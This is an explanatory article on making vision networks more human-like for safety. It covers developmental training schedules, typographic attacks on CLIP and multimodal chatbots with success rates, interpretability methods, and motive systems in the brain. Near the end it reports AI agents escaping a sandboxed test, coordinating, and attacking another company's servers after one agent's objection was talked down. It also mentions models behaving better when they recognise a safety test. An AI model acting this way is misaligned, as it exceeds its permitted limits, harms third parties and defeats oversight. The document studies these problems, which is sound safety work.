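Someone with 20/600 vision has to be 20 feet away to see what a person with normal sight sees from 600 feet. On a 224-pixel image, a blur of about 9 pixels simulates 20/600 vision, compared with 0.3 pixels for 20/20 vision. Blending the colour image with its greyscale version simulates poor colour vision, and the share of colour rises from zero at birth to 100%.

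Contrast sensitivity, the ability to see faint differences between light and dark, takes more work. A program splits each image into wave patterns of different widths and directions, then deletes those with less power than

$$T_t = \frac{\beta\, P_{\max}\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\ 1)}$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest pattern, $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at age $t$ months on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are settings. With $\beta$ at 0.0001 and $C_t$ near zero, the program deletes every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. At full sensitivity it deletes nothing. Unlike blur, which removes fine detail even when it is bold, this step removes only faint patterns, whatever their width.

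The researchers trained three main versions for 300 passes each. The version that favours shape ages one month per pass, so its development takes up all of training. The balanced version ages two months per pass, which leaves half of training for adult vision, and the version that favours accuracy ages four, which leaves three-quarters. The control networks had the same design and saw the same photographs, with some random blurring and greyscale, so they also learned from degraded images.

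### Shape, damage and attacks

On Ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs, the control ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The version that favours accuracy had a shape bias of 70% and an accuracy of 65.0%. The balanced version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the version that favours shape reached 90%, within the human range. The balanced schedule also raised shape bias in eight other network designs.

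Lu and colleagues chose these three versions partly for their shape bias on a smaller image set, so their high scores on the same test were expected. One of the more informative tests uses pictures of ordinary scenes that hide a large shape, such as a cat formed by the buildings of a city. The version that favours shape named the hidden shape 36.2% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the control and 15.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The comparison with GPT-4o is weak because the prompt printed in the paper only asked for one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels and did not mention a hidden shape, so naming the scene arguably followed the instructions.

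The balanced version also handled damaged images much better than the control. When the damage was severe, it was about twice as accurate under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on problems such as compression and missing pixels. The weather effects included rain, drizzle, snow and an icy window, but not fog, which caused VOneNet the most trouble.

The developmental diet raised accuracy against a multi-step adversarial attack from 11% to 39%. But this attack changed no input value by more than 0.001, about a sixteenth of the usual limit on ImageNet. VOneNet also did well against attacks this weak but failed at the usual limit, so the developmental diet needs to be tested at that limit before anyone relies on it as a defence.

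Adversarially trained networks also resisted these attacks well, although they took 4.62 times as long to train. Lu and colleagues report that the developmental network outperformed the adversarially trained ones against "black-box" attacks, but those attacks were only random noise.

### Which ingredient matters, and does the order?

To separate the effects of the three aspects of vision, the researchers trained networks in which only some aspects matured and the rest were adult from the start. Each figure comes from a single trained network.

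| What matured during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% |
| Acuity | 41% |
| Acuity and colour | 44% |
| Contrast sensitivity | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

Contrast alone produced about three-quarters of the gain. It also improved robustness the most, while acuity and colour helped mainly with some kinds of blur and with compression. These results fit poorly with the idea that blurry infant vision is what matters, and they suggest that a preference for low frequencies does not fully explain robustness.

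An independent study found more benefit from blur and colour. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, trained networks on unlabelled videos of objects. The images went from blurred to sharp and from grey to colour, and the networks learned to treat neighbouring frames as similar. Each of these changes made object recognition more robust, although none of them imitated contrast sensitivity. Which change helps most may therefore depend on how the network learns.

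A schedule that starts with poor images also gives the network a mixture of good and poor ones, and the mixture alone might explain its preference for shape. Lu and colleagues tested this by shuffling the order in which the levels of blur, contrast and colour appeared. After about 20 months of simulated age, the network trained in the natural order had a consistently higher shape bias than the shuffled one, across three training runs. Its preference for shape appeared within the first ten or so passes and persisted when the images later became sharp.

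So order matters for shape bias. The researchers did not report the same comparison for damaged images or attacks. The shuffled network might do as well or better on those, since its training includes poor images until the end. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* reports that training on a mixture of clear and blurry images made networks more sensitive to shape and more robust to several kinds of noise.

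The order in which infants see different things may matter, as may changes in how clearly they see. Neuroscience News' *Visual Diet Shapes Development in Infants* describes a 2023 experiment with pictures from cameras worn on babies' heads. A network learned better when it was trained on the youngest babies' views first than when the ages came in random order.

### The ecological vision hypothesis

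*Ecological Vision Hypothesis*, a 2026 article in the *Annual Review of Vision Science*, proposes more broadly that people see robustly because they often encounter blur, noise and partly hidden objects and learn to cope with them. If so, networks trained under similar conditions should become more robust and more like people. Adults encounter these conditions too, so the hypothesis does not require a special period in infancy, and the results with unordered mixtures support it as much as the developmental results do.

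The article also conjectures that networks need information about three-dimensional scenes and shapes. Blurring a photograph of a chair, for example, cannot teach a network what the chair's back looks like. Two recent results fit this conjecture. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, found that transformers moved from relying on colour to shape when they saw many views of the same object. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, report that networks trained on sequences of views, along with information about the viewer's movement, matched people's accuracy in experiments on 3D perception.

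However, "ecological" covers many kinds of realistic change, and not all of them help much. *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning* reports that training on Ecoset's everyday categories made networks only modestly more similar to people. The hypothesis is also hard to test on the largest current models, which already train on many blurred and noisy pictures. Lu's team used at most 1.5 million images, so it remains unclear whether a developmental schedule would add anything for those larger models.

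### Is shape bias a safety property?

Shape bias would be a safety property if raising it made a network behave better, but the standard test may not measure it well. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the repainting spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which favours texture in networks. People taking the test answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

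Burgert's team instead removed one cue at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when texture was smoothed away. When images were cut into a six-by-six grid and the pieces shuffled, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. These results suggest that the network depends mostly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. With a newer training recipe, it kept 62% of its accuracy on the shuffled images.

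The score is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how much a network recognises. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures would have the same shape bias, 80%, as one that identifies 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. When they stored networks' weights with less and less precision, accuracy fell but shape bias on the standard test rose. With clearer pictures of shapes and textures, ResNet-50's preference for texture dropped from 77% to 49%.

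Adversarial training raised shape bias on the old test but made no significant difference on the new one. That may partly explain why the comparison of 118 networks linked classifying by shape with resistance to attacks.

Even a genuine increase in shape bias does not reliably make a network more robust. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) trained networks on drawings that kept only the edges of objects. Out of 400 pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, these networks followed the shape in 155, compared with 144 after training on painted images and 63 after ordinary training. Yet only training on the painted images considerably improved performance on damaged pictures. The most robust network was trained on painted edges overlaid with the original photograph, and the overlay sharply reduced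 its shape bias. Mummadi's team concluded that the variety of styles had made the networks robust and that shape bias was a by-product.

The same could be true of the developmental diet. Shape bias and robustness rose together across its three versions, but so did the network's exposure to poor images. Deleting faint patterns stops a network from learning to depend on them, which could make it harder to fool and, separately, more reliant on outlines. The shuffled network could help test this, because it was trained on the same mixture of images but ended up with a lower shape bias. If it is just as robust as the network trained in the natural order, shape bias doesn't explain the robustness of either.

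For now, shape bias is best treated as a loose sign of robustness, which developers can measure directly. Shape bias may still help supervisors if it makes a system's mistakes more human-like. But a stronger shape bias is not always better. Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate networks were sensitive to both shape and texture, and *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) likewise argues for combining the two. Which cues are useful also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite images rely more on texture and those for medical images more on colour, so pushing either towards shape could make it perform worse.

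## Reading networks with the methods of neuroscience

Researchers who test for shape bias use a network's answers to infer what it relies on, and different tests have given different results for the same network. Interpretability researchers study how a network's internal activity leads to its output, and they have borrowed many of their methods from neuroscience. Mineault and colleagues count these methods as a form of assurance because a developer could use them to find out what a network has learned before relying on it.

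Much of this work concerns CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with captions, and how it can misidentify an object that has a handwritten label on it.

### Recording single units

Neuroscientists learned much of what they know about V1 by placing an electrode beside a cell, showing an animal many patterns and noting which ones made the cell fire. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported similar recordings from people with epilepsy who had electrodes deep in their brains. Some cells responded to one particular person. One fired for photographs and sketches of the actor Halle Berry and for her written name.

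Goh, Olah and colleagues looked for similar units in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). For each unit, they collected the photographs and the pictures of printed English words that activated it most. They also used a program to adjust an image step by step to make the unit as active as possible. This works much like an adversarial attack, except that the program raises one unit's activity instead of the network's error.

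One unit responded to Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him and to the printed word "spider". The researchers sampled 50 units and could identify a theme in 38. Nine others responded to several unrelated things, and the researchers could not make sense of the remaining three. Because the sample was small, the true share of units with a clear theme could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

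Looking only at the strongest responses can make a unit seem more specialised than it is. Goh and colleagues therefore labelled about 650 pictures that activated one unit to different degrees. More than 90% of the pictures that activated it most strongly were related to Donald Trump, but it also responded, more weakly, to politicians who had worked with him. The name "Trump unit" describes its extreme responses better than its ordinary ones. Recordings alone also don't show how a unit's activity affects the rest of the network.

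### A dog that becomes a piggy bank

If the same unit in CLIP responds to an object and to its written name, the name alone might make CLIP detect the object. Goh and colleagues tested this by putting wrong labels on household objects. In the best-known result, described by The Decoder, CLIP classified an apple with a note saying "iPod" as an iPod. Researchers call this a typographic attack.

To measure how often such attacks work, Goh and colleagues printed a piece of text eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The text changed 7% to 8% of the pixels. They counted an attack as successful if the intended category became CLIP's top answer.

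| Printed text | Intended category | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

The researchers found three of these attacks by examining what individual units respond to. One unit responded to piggy banks and also to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign, which suggested that adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog might make the network label it a piggy bank. Safety testers need this kind of warning, because someone who knew only the list of categories would have little reason to try "$$$" or "meow". But the researchers found the "shark" attack by trying short category names, so ordinary testing would also have exposed the general weakness.

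The attack needs only pen and paper. A human supervisor would still recognise the apple and would easily notice the attack, unlike a change too faint to see. People feel a milder version of the conflict in the Stroop effect, where they take longer to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names a different colour.

### Activity as directions in a space

CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, yet OpenAI reports that its researchers could not find a single unit that represents San Francisco. They suspect the information lies in a combination of many units. Neuroscientists had faced the same problem in the motor cortex. In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues found that each cell there responds during many different arm movements, but the cells' combined activity indicates the direction of a monkey's reach.

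To study combinations, researchers treat each unit's activity as one coordinate, so that a picture becomes a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. A simple way to find the direction for a concept is to subtract one average from another:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

Suppose that three units have average activity of (5, 2, 4) for pictures that contain writing and (2, 2, 0) for pictures that do not. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (3, 0, 4). Multiplying each average by the direction, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives a score of 31 with writing and 6 without. A new picture with activity (4, 1, 3) scores 24, which is closer to 31 than to 6, so it probably contains writing. This method can work even if no single unit specialises in writing.

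A linear probe does the same job but learns the best direction from labelled examples. Qian and colleagues used directions of this kind to compare networks with monkeys. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used probes to find where in CLIP the writing in an image has its effect. They printed a wrong category name on each photograph, then trained two probes at every layer, one to identify the object and the other to identify the word. Information about the object built up gradually across the layers, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose abruptly in the second half of the network. At the last layer, the word probe was more than 99% accurate.

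A probe can show that information is present even if the network never uses it. For instance, a layer might encode which camera took a photograph even though that information doesn't affect any of the network's answers. To find out what the answers depend on, researchers have to interfere with the network.

### Removing and stimulating parts

Nineteenth-century doctors worked out what some brain areas do by observing what patients could no longer do after an injury. Later researchers deliberately damaged or stimulated parts of animals' brains. In an artificial network, researchers can mimic an injury by setting a part's output to zero and running the same picture through the network again. They call this ablation.

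Hufe and colleagues worked with versions of CLIP built as vision transformers. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, and each head mixes information from different patches of the picture in its own way. The network gathers a summary of the whole picture in an extra list of numbers, called the class token. Hufe and colleagues scored each head by how much of its attention went to writing when it updated the class token:

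$$T = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)}$$

Here $A_t(x)$ is the head's attention to patch $t$ of picture $x$, and the sum in the numerator covers only patches with writing. Most heads did not attend more to these patches than to others. The few that did were all in the second half of the network, and the probe's accuracy at identifying the word rose sharply only after those heads.

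The score alone could be misleading, because the researchers had always put the writing at the bottom of the picture, and a head that attended to the bottom of every picture would also have scored highly. Their next step helps with this problem because it used pictures with the writing in random places. They went through the heads in order of score and tried removing each one's contribution to the class token. They kept a removal only if it reduced the mistakes that the writing caused, and they stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by one percentage point.

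Removing at most 10.1% of the heads raised accuracy on the labelled ImageNet pictures by up to 22 points. The researchers also increased and decreased how much the picture could influence the class token through those heads, and the attacks worked more often when that influence was stronger. This is much stronger evidence that CLIP's mistakes depend on those heads than a probe can give.

Stimulation works in the opposite direction. Goh and colleagues found that CLIP seems to represent some emotions as combinations of other feelings, such as boredom as relaxed plus grumpy. To check such results, they gave CLIP a blank picture, artificially raised the activity of the most important unit for an emotion, and confirmed that the picture was then a better match for that emotion's word.

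### Sparse coding

Units that respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemantic, are a problem for all these methods. Goh and colleagues describe one that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and one in an older network that responds to both cats' heads and cars. Removing such a unit would disrupt how the network processes everything the unit responds to, and a single label for it would be wrong much of the time.

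One remedy comes from a theory of V1. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images* (1996), Bruno Olshausen and David Field suggested that V1 describes each small part of a scene with as few active cells as possible. They looked for a set of patterns $\phi_i$ from which a program could rebuild small patches of natural photographs, using only a few patterns for each patch:

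$$\min_{\phi,\,a} \; \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the brightness of the patch at each point, $a_i$ is how much of pattern $i$ the description uses, and $\sigma$ sets the scale. The first term is the error in the rebuilt patch. The second grows as the description uses more of the patterns, and $S$ can be as simple as the absolute value. For each of many patches, the program found the best amounts and then adjusted the patterns slightly. The patterns turned into small stripes and edges at different angles, much like those that V1 cells respond to most strongly, although the program used no data from a brain.

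A sparse autoencoder applies the same idea to a network's activity instead of a photograph. It takes the list of activities $h$ from one layer, turns it into a longer list of features $f$ and tries to rebuild $h$ from them:

$$f = \max(0,\; W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

$$\min \; \sum_h \Big( \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \Big)$$

Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the layer's activity. Training usually keeps these columns at a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the feature values tiny and the columns long. Olshausen and Field's program searched for the best amount of each feature for every image patch, whereas the autoencoder calculates the amounts in a single step.

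A small example shows how this can separate the meanings of a polysemantic unit. Suppose that a layer has two units, and that cats produce activity in the direction (1, 0), pizzas in the direction (0, 1) and cars in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The first unit then responds to cats and cars, and the second to pizzas and cars. If a picture produces the activity (3, 4), a car at strength 5 would explain it exactly, but so would a cat at strength 3 and a pizza at strength 4. The strengths total 5 for the car and 7 for the cat and pizza, so the penalty is lower for the car. Three features can therefore share two units, as long as few of them are active at once. If the picture actually shows a cat beside a pizza, the method wrongly identifies a car.

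In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used this method on a very small language model with 512 units and found features that seemed to have clear meanings, including one for God. Larger models proved more difficult. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 guide to the field, describes the disappointing results that followed. Different teams' feature maps of the same model did not match. A feature that seemed to mean God might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text unrelated to religion. When researchers used features for practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally did as well or better.

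Results on vision models are similarly mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that features from CLIP's image side had much more consistent meanings than its units did, by a measure the researchers had checked against people's judgements. In *Steering CLIP's Vision Transformer with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Sonia Joseph and colleagues made CLIP harder to fool with written labels by suppressing particular features. But only 10% to 15% of the features and units they tested could steer the output, so a feature that is easy to name may have little effect on what the model does.

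Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, found CLIP's text-reading heads without training an autoencoder at all. They drew thousands of random directions in the output of the attention heads and measured how much each patch pushed a head's output along each direction:

$$\text{influence of patch } j = A_j\,(V_j - F)$$

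Here $A_j$ is the head's attention to the patch, $V_j$ is how far the patch's contribution points along the direction, and $F$ is the average of the $V_j$, weighted by attention. A patch has a large influence if the head attends to it and $V_j$ is far from $F$. The search selected the heads in which patches with writing had the most influence, and took less than a minute for each of five CLIP models. In one of them, switching off the selected heads raised accuracy on photographs of labelled objects from 53.4% to 76.2%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than one percentage point.

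### Written labels and newer models

Many chatbots that accept pictures process them with CLIP or a similar model, so they might share its weakness. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed hundreds of kinds of object, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. They also made a copy of each picture with the writing covered. The models had to choose between the object and the word, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

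| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet50) | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| CLIP (ViT-L, larger input) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA, 8 billion parameters | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Both LLaVA models, which are open chatbots, process pictures with the ViT-L version of CLIP listed in the table. The smaller one was fooled about as often as CLIP itself, but the larger one usually gave the right answer. The writing evidently doesn't erase the object from CLIP's activity, and a better language model can recover it. Size isn't the whole explanation, since the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 did worse than the 4-billion-parameter one. All these models are at least a year old, so the table doesn't show how today's leading models would do.

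A few attention heads explain the fault less well in chatbots than in CLIP. When Liu and colleagues switched off text-reading heads in the image-processing parts of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, accuracy on questions about pictures with misleading text rose by less than two points on average. CLIP's answer depends on the class token, whereas these models pass information about every patch of the image to the language model, so the text in a picture may affect the answer by many other routes. A developer who understands the fault in CLIP would still have to study the chatbot separately.

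Stopping a model from reading is a crude remedy, because a self-driving car has to read road signs. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image-processing network that accepts instructions in words. The network was less affected by written labels when told to ignore the writing, and it also read better when told to read.

### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

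These methods are hard to judge on a brain or a large network because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscience's methods on a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip through a microscope and reconstructed all its connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate each of its 3,510 transistors. They treated the start of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

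They began with lesions, forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game still reached its first picture. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, any one of another 200 stopped two, and any one of another 186 stopped only one. Damaging any one of the rest, nearly half of the total, made no difference.

Each transistor on the chip is part of a simple circuit, such as one that adds two numbers, and any program can use that circuit. If Donkey Kong needs a certain operation to start and the other two games do not, damage to that circuit will stop only Donkey Kong. A neuroscientist who got this result from a brain might conclude that some of the 186 are Donkey Kong transistors. The lesion does show that a transistor is necessary for the game, but it doesn't show that the transistor's job has anything to do with the game.

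Recording single transistors was misleading too. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few were strongly tuned to brightness, much as a V1 cell is tuned to an edge, but none of the five examples they show directly helps set it. The match probably arose because the chip's work and the screen's brightness both change over the course of the game.

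"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" breaks down the combined activity of a chip's transistors into six components. Two tracked the chip's clock, and one tracked whether the chip was reading from memory or writing to it. These findings are correct, but they don't reveal that the chip repeatedly fetches, decodes and carries out instructions, which is what an engineering student would want to know.

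### Does complete access solve the problem?

Interpretability researchers can reply that networks are much easier to study than brains. A neuroscientist records a few hundred noisy cells in an area with millions. Someone with a copy of a network can record every unit without noise, show it the same picture as often as they like, and change any connection. Mineault and colleagues want to apply interpretability methods to digital twins of the visual system partly for this reason.

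However, complete access is not enough by itself. Jonas and Kording had all the same advantages, since they could read every transistor at every moment and damage any of them, but they still did not learn how the chip works.

They blame the experiments and the lack of theory more than the data. Starting a game uses many operations at once, so a lesion cannot show which one it has disrupted. The lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single calculation, but they chose not to write special programs for it because a neuroscientist cannot do the equivalent with an animal. They could also have looked for an adder if they had known that processors contain them.

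Work on CLIP shows how much controlled tests can help researchers who study networks. Hufe and colleagues compared pictures that differed only in whether they carried a wrong word, which comes close to isolating one operation. They tested a specific idea, that some attention heads pass on writing, and checked that these heads also mattered for pictures they hadn't used to find them. Switching the heads off improved accuracy on every set of pictures with wrong words that they tried, both printed and photographed. A "Donkey Kong transistor", which seems to matter only to that game, would probably fail a similar test on a new game.

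The heads might still have other functions. In one of the five models, switching them off lowered accuracy at identifying types of aircraft by 1.7 points, perhaps because the writing on a plane helps to identify it. The evidence supports a narrow claim about how writing misleads CLIP and leaves most of the network unexplained. CLIP also has no circuit diagram that could be used to check a fuller explanation.

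### Interpretability in late 2026

Researchers disagree about how much of a large network they will ever be able to explain. In autumn 2026 Nick Cammarata, who worked on the CLIP paper and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that polysemantic units are much less of a problem than most of the field had thought. His team's early checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model, suggest that about 90% of units have one main function when they are strongly active in a given direction, positive or negative. If this holds up, researchers may be able to read many units directly and would need sparse autoencoders less.

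Reactions ranged from talk of a historic breakthrough to polite interest. In *I Can See Everything*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls the work solid but warns against comparing the 90% with an earlier 1.7%, because the two figures measure different things. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a more hopeful essay, accepts that Cammarata could be right about the units and wrong about what follows from them. Knowing what each unit does may not explain the network, just as naming what each transistor does would not have explained the microprocessor.

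Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of the hope of understanding AI systems' inner workings before the systems become overwhelmingly powerful. But at least one leading team, Neel Nanda's at Google DeepMind, no longer makes explaining whole models its main goal. In December 2025 it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had turned to work that it can test on the safety problems of today's models.

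The main example Nanda's team used was an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than in use. Lindsey's team altered Claude's internal activity to weaken this recognition, then looked at how it behaved. The method is a form of stimulation, and it can improve a safety test even if no one understands the rest of the model.

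Another approach translates a model's activity into ordinary language. In December 2025 Anthropic described language models trained to answer questions about their own activity. Researchers also continue to work on sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a new version.

A fluent description of a network's activity can be as misleading as the name "Donkey Kong transistor". Before a developer relies on such a description, somebody has to change the activity it describes and check whether the network's behaviour changes as the description predicts.

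## Copying how the brain ties perception to motives

Even a developer who could read everything a network perceives would not know what the system will do about it, because that also depends on its goals. Suppose that two self-driving cars see the same man at the kerb, and both estimate a 5% chance that he will step into the road. Each car scores an action $a$ by its expected value:

$$\text{value}(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s)$$

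Here $P(s \mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to outcome $s$, which depends on perception and prediction, and $U(s)$ is the score the designers gave that outcome. Suppose slowing down loses 2 points and rules out a collision. In the first car, a collision scores −1,000, so driving on loses 50 points on average and the car slows down. In the second, a collision scores −10, so driving on loses only 0.5 points on average and the car keeps its speed. Sharper vision would improve the 5% estimate but leave both collision scores unchanged.

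Choosing those scores well is a specification problem. Some researchers look to the brain because evolution has already connected what animals perceive to what they want. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told the podcast host Paul Middlebrooks (2024) that alignment was in some sense the most fundamental of three questions on which AI could learn from biology. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

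### A learner and its steering system

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, divides the brain into two interacting parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the brain and learns nearly everything it knows during the animal's life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has wiring largely fixed by the genome and supplies the rewards that set the learning subsystem's goals. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares the learning subsystem to a neural network that starts with random weights. Its author suggested in 2016 that evolution built many specialised cost functions, or measures of failure, to train different parts of the cortex.

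If Byrnes is right, engineers who copy the ventral stream are copying only the part of the brain that learns. V1 and IT are both cortex, so a network could match them perfectly and still lack a counterpart to the system that makes an animal care about what it sees. Dividing the brain this way is a simplification, and neuroscientists disagree about how much of the cortex the genome wires in advance. But the proposal depends only on a weaker claim, that a fairly small and mostly innate system sets the goals for a much larger one that learns.

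Developers could work out how human social instincts operate and build a modified version into an AI system, or they could keep the two-part design and choose quite different rewards. Byrnes wants researchers to pursue both, since neither is far enough along to judge.

### From seeing distress to wanting to help

Suppose Anna sees a friend burn his hand on a pan. Her visual system identifies the friend, the hand and the pan, and other learned areas of her brain infer that he is in pain. Someone who wished him harm would perceive the same thing. On Byrnes's account, Anna's learned areas send predictions about the situation to the steering subsystem, which produces an unpleasant feeling and a negative reward. Anna then looks for a way to end the feeling, such as fetching cold water. If that works, the relief makes her quicker to help next time.

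If the man with the burnt hand had been tormenting Anna for years, she might feel a flash of pleasure instead of pity. The steering subsystem must therefore respond to more than the fact that someone is in pain. Nobody has identified the circuit that determines which of the two feelings she has.

A more basic difficulty is that the steering circuits formed before Anna had met her friend or had any concept of a burn. Those concepts are now patterns of activity in her cortex, and which cells are involved depends on her experience. Her genes cannot contain an instruction to connect the steering circuits to the cells that represent "my friend is hurt", because the corresponding cells will represent something else in another person's brain.

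An experiment on rats, described by Byrnes in *Inner alignment in salt starved rats*, shows how the brain can get around this in a simpler case. The rats learned that when a lever appeared, they would get an unpleasantly salty squirt of water, and they shied away from the lever. Experimenters then made them short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached it eagerly, even though they had not yet tasted salt while short of it. A system that had only stored "this lever is bad" would have kept avoiding it.

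The steering subsystem doesn't need to recognise the lever to do this. The tongue reports salt over a fixed pathway, and a learned predictor can use that report as its training signal. Let $h$ be the activity in the cortex, $s$ the salt signal and $\hat{s} = w^\top h$ the prediction. After each squirt, the weights change by a simple rule:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(s - \hat{s})\,h$$

If the lever produces an activity of 1 in one unit, salt gives a signal of 1 and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.5, the prediction rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over three updates. The lever alone then produces a strong prediction of salt. Whichever cells did the learning, the output means "salt is coming", so a fixed circuit can use it. The circuit could multiply the prediction by the body's current need for salt, which is negative when the rat has plenty and positive when it is short. When the rat runs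 short of salt, the lever would go from repellent to attractive without any new learning.

This works because the tongue provides the right answer to learn from, but no sense organ detects another person's pain. Byrnes suspects that crude innate detectors for things like faces and cries provide a starting signal, and that learned predictors extend it to subtler signs. But a predictor trained on cries might respond to an actor's sobbing and miss a friend who suffers in silence. Researchers do not yet know how fixed circuits come to recognise suffering that someone has only read about in a letter.

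In a comment on the essay, a reader points out a similar gap in evolution. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, yet people do not have genetic fitness as a direct goal. The reader suggests that an abstract goal can be hard to install in a brain-like system even if it is simple to state. Unlike a taste for salt, "do not harm people" is abstract in much the same way as genetic fitness.

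### What hunger controls

Zador's essay *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026) starts from a security failure. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were working on a cybersecurity test, each supposedly sealed off from the others. They broke out and began communicating, and roughly 700 joined a several-day attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Before the attack, one agent wrote that they should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but it dropped the objection after another agent urged it to keep going.

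Zador concludes that the agents knew they were breaking the rules but did not care, and he defines both words in observable terms. Knowing means that the system's internal activity encodes the harm, and caring means that this information affects how the system behaves. Interpretability researchers can test for knowing by using a linear probe to show that a network represents the harm, and for caring by removing that information and checking whether the network's actions change.

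Zador proposes copying biology, where a small set of motives keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system. Large language models learn mostly from text, but only a last round of training rewards helpful, harmless behaviour. The essay calls that behaviour a veneer that is easy to strip away.

Good evidence shows that a few neurons can exert such control. AgRP neurons, a small group in the hypothalamus, are quiet when an animal has eaten and active when it needs food. Knowable Magazine's *Neurons that make us feel hangry* describes a mouse sleeping off a large meal. When researchers switched on its AgRP neurons with blue light, it woke up and ate again. Siemian, Arenivar and colleagues (2021) used a task in which mice distinguish feeling hungry from feeling full. Activating the AgRP neurons of well-fed mice made them respond as if they had been fasting, while neurons in a neighbouring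 part of the hypothalamus did not produce this hunger-like state. Hunger also speeds up learning of tasks that lead to food, according to BIDMC's *Researchers Discover How Hunger Boosts Learning About Food in Mice* (2021).

The light changed how the mouse acted on what it already knew about food, without teaching it anything new. This is the kind of control Zador has in mind. But according to another article in The Transmitter, hunger has no single location in the brain, although these cells play an outsized part. People can also fast for a cause, so the larger system can overrule the drive, yet it can't easily reason the hunger away. The OpenAI agent, by contrast, dropped its objection after a little urging from another agent.

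Concentrating an AI system's motives in one place would make them easier to inspect and protect, but also easier for someone to take over. The same experiments show this danger, since anyone with access to the AgRP neurons can make a full mouse want food. Likewise, anyone who could edit an AI system's compact set of motives would control the whole system.

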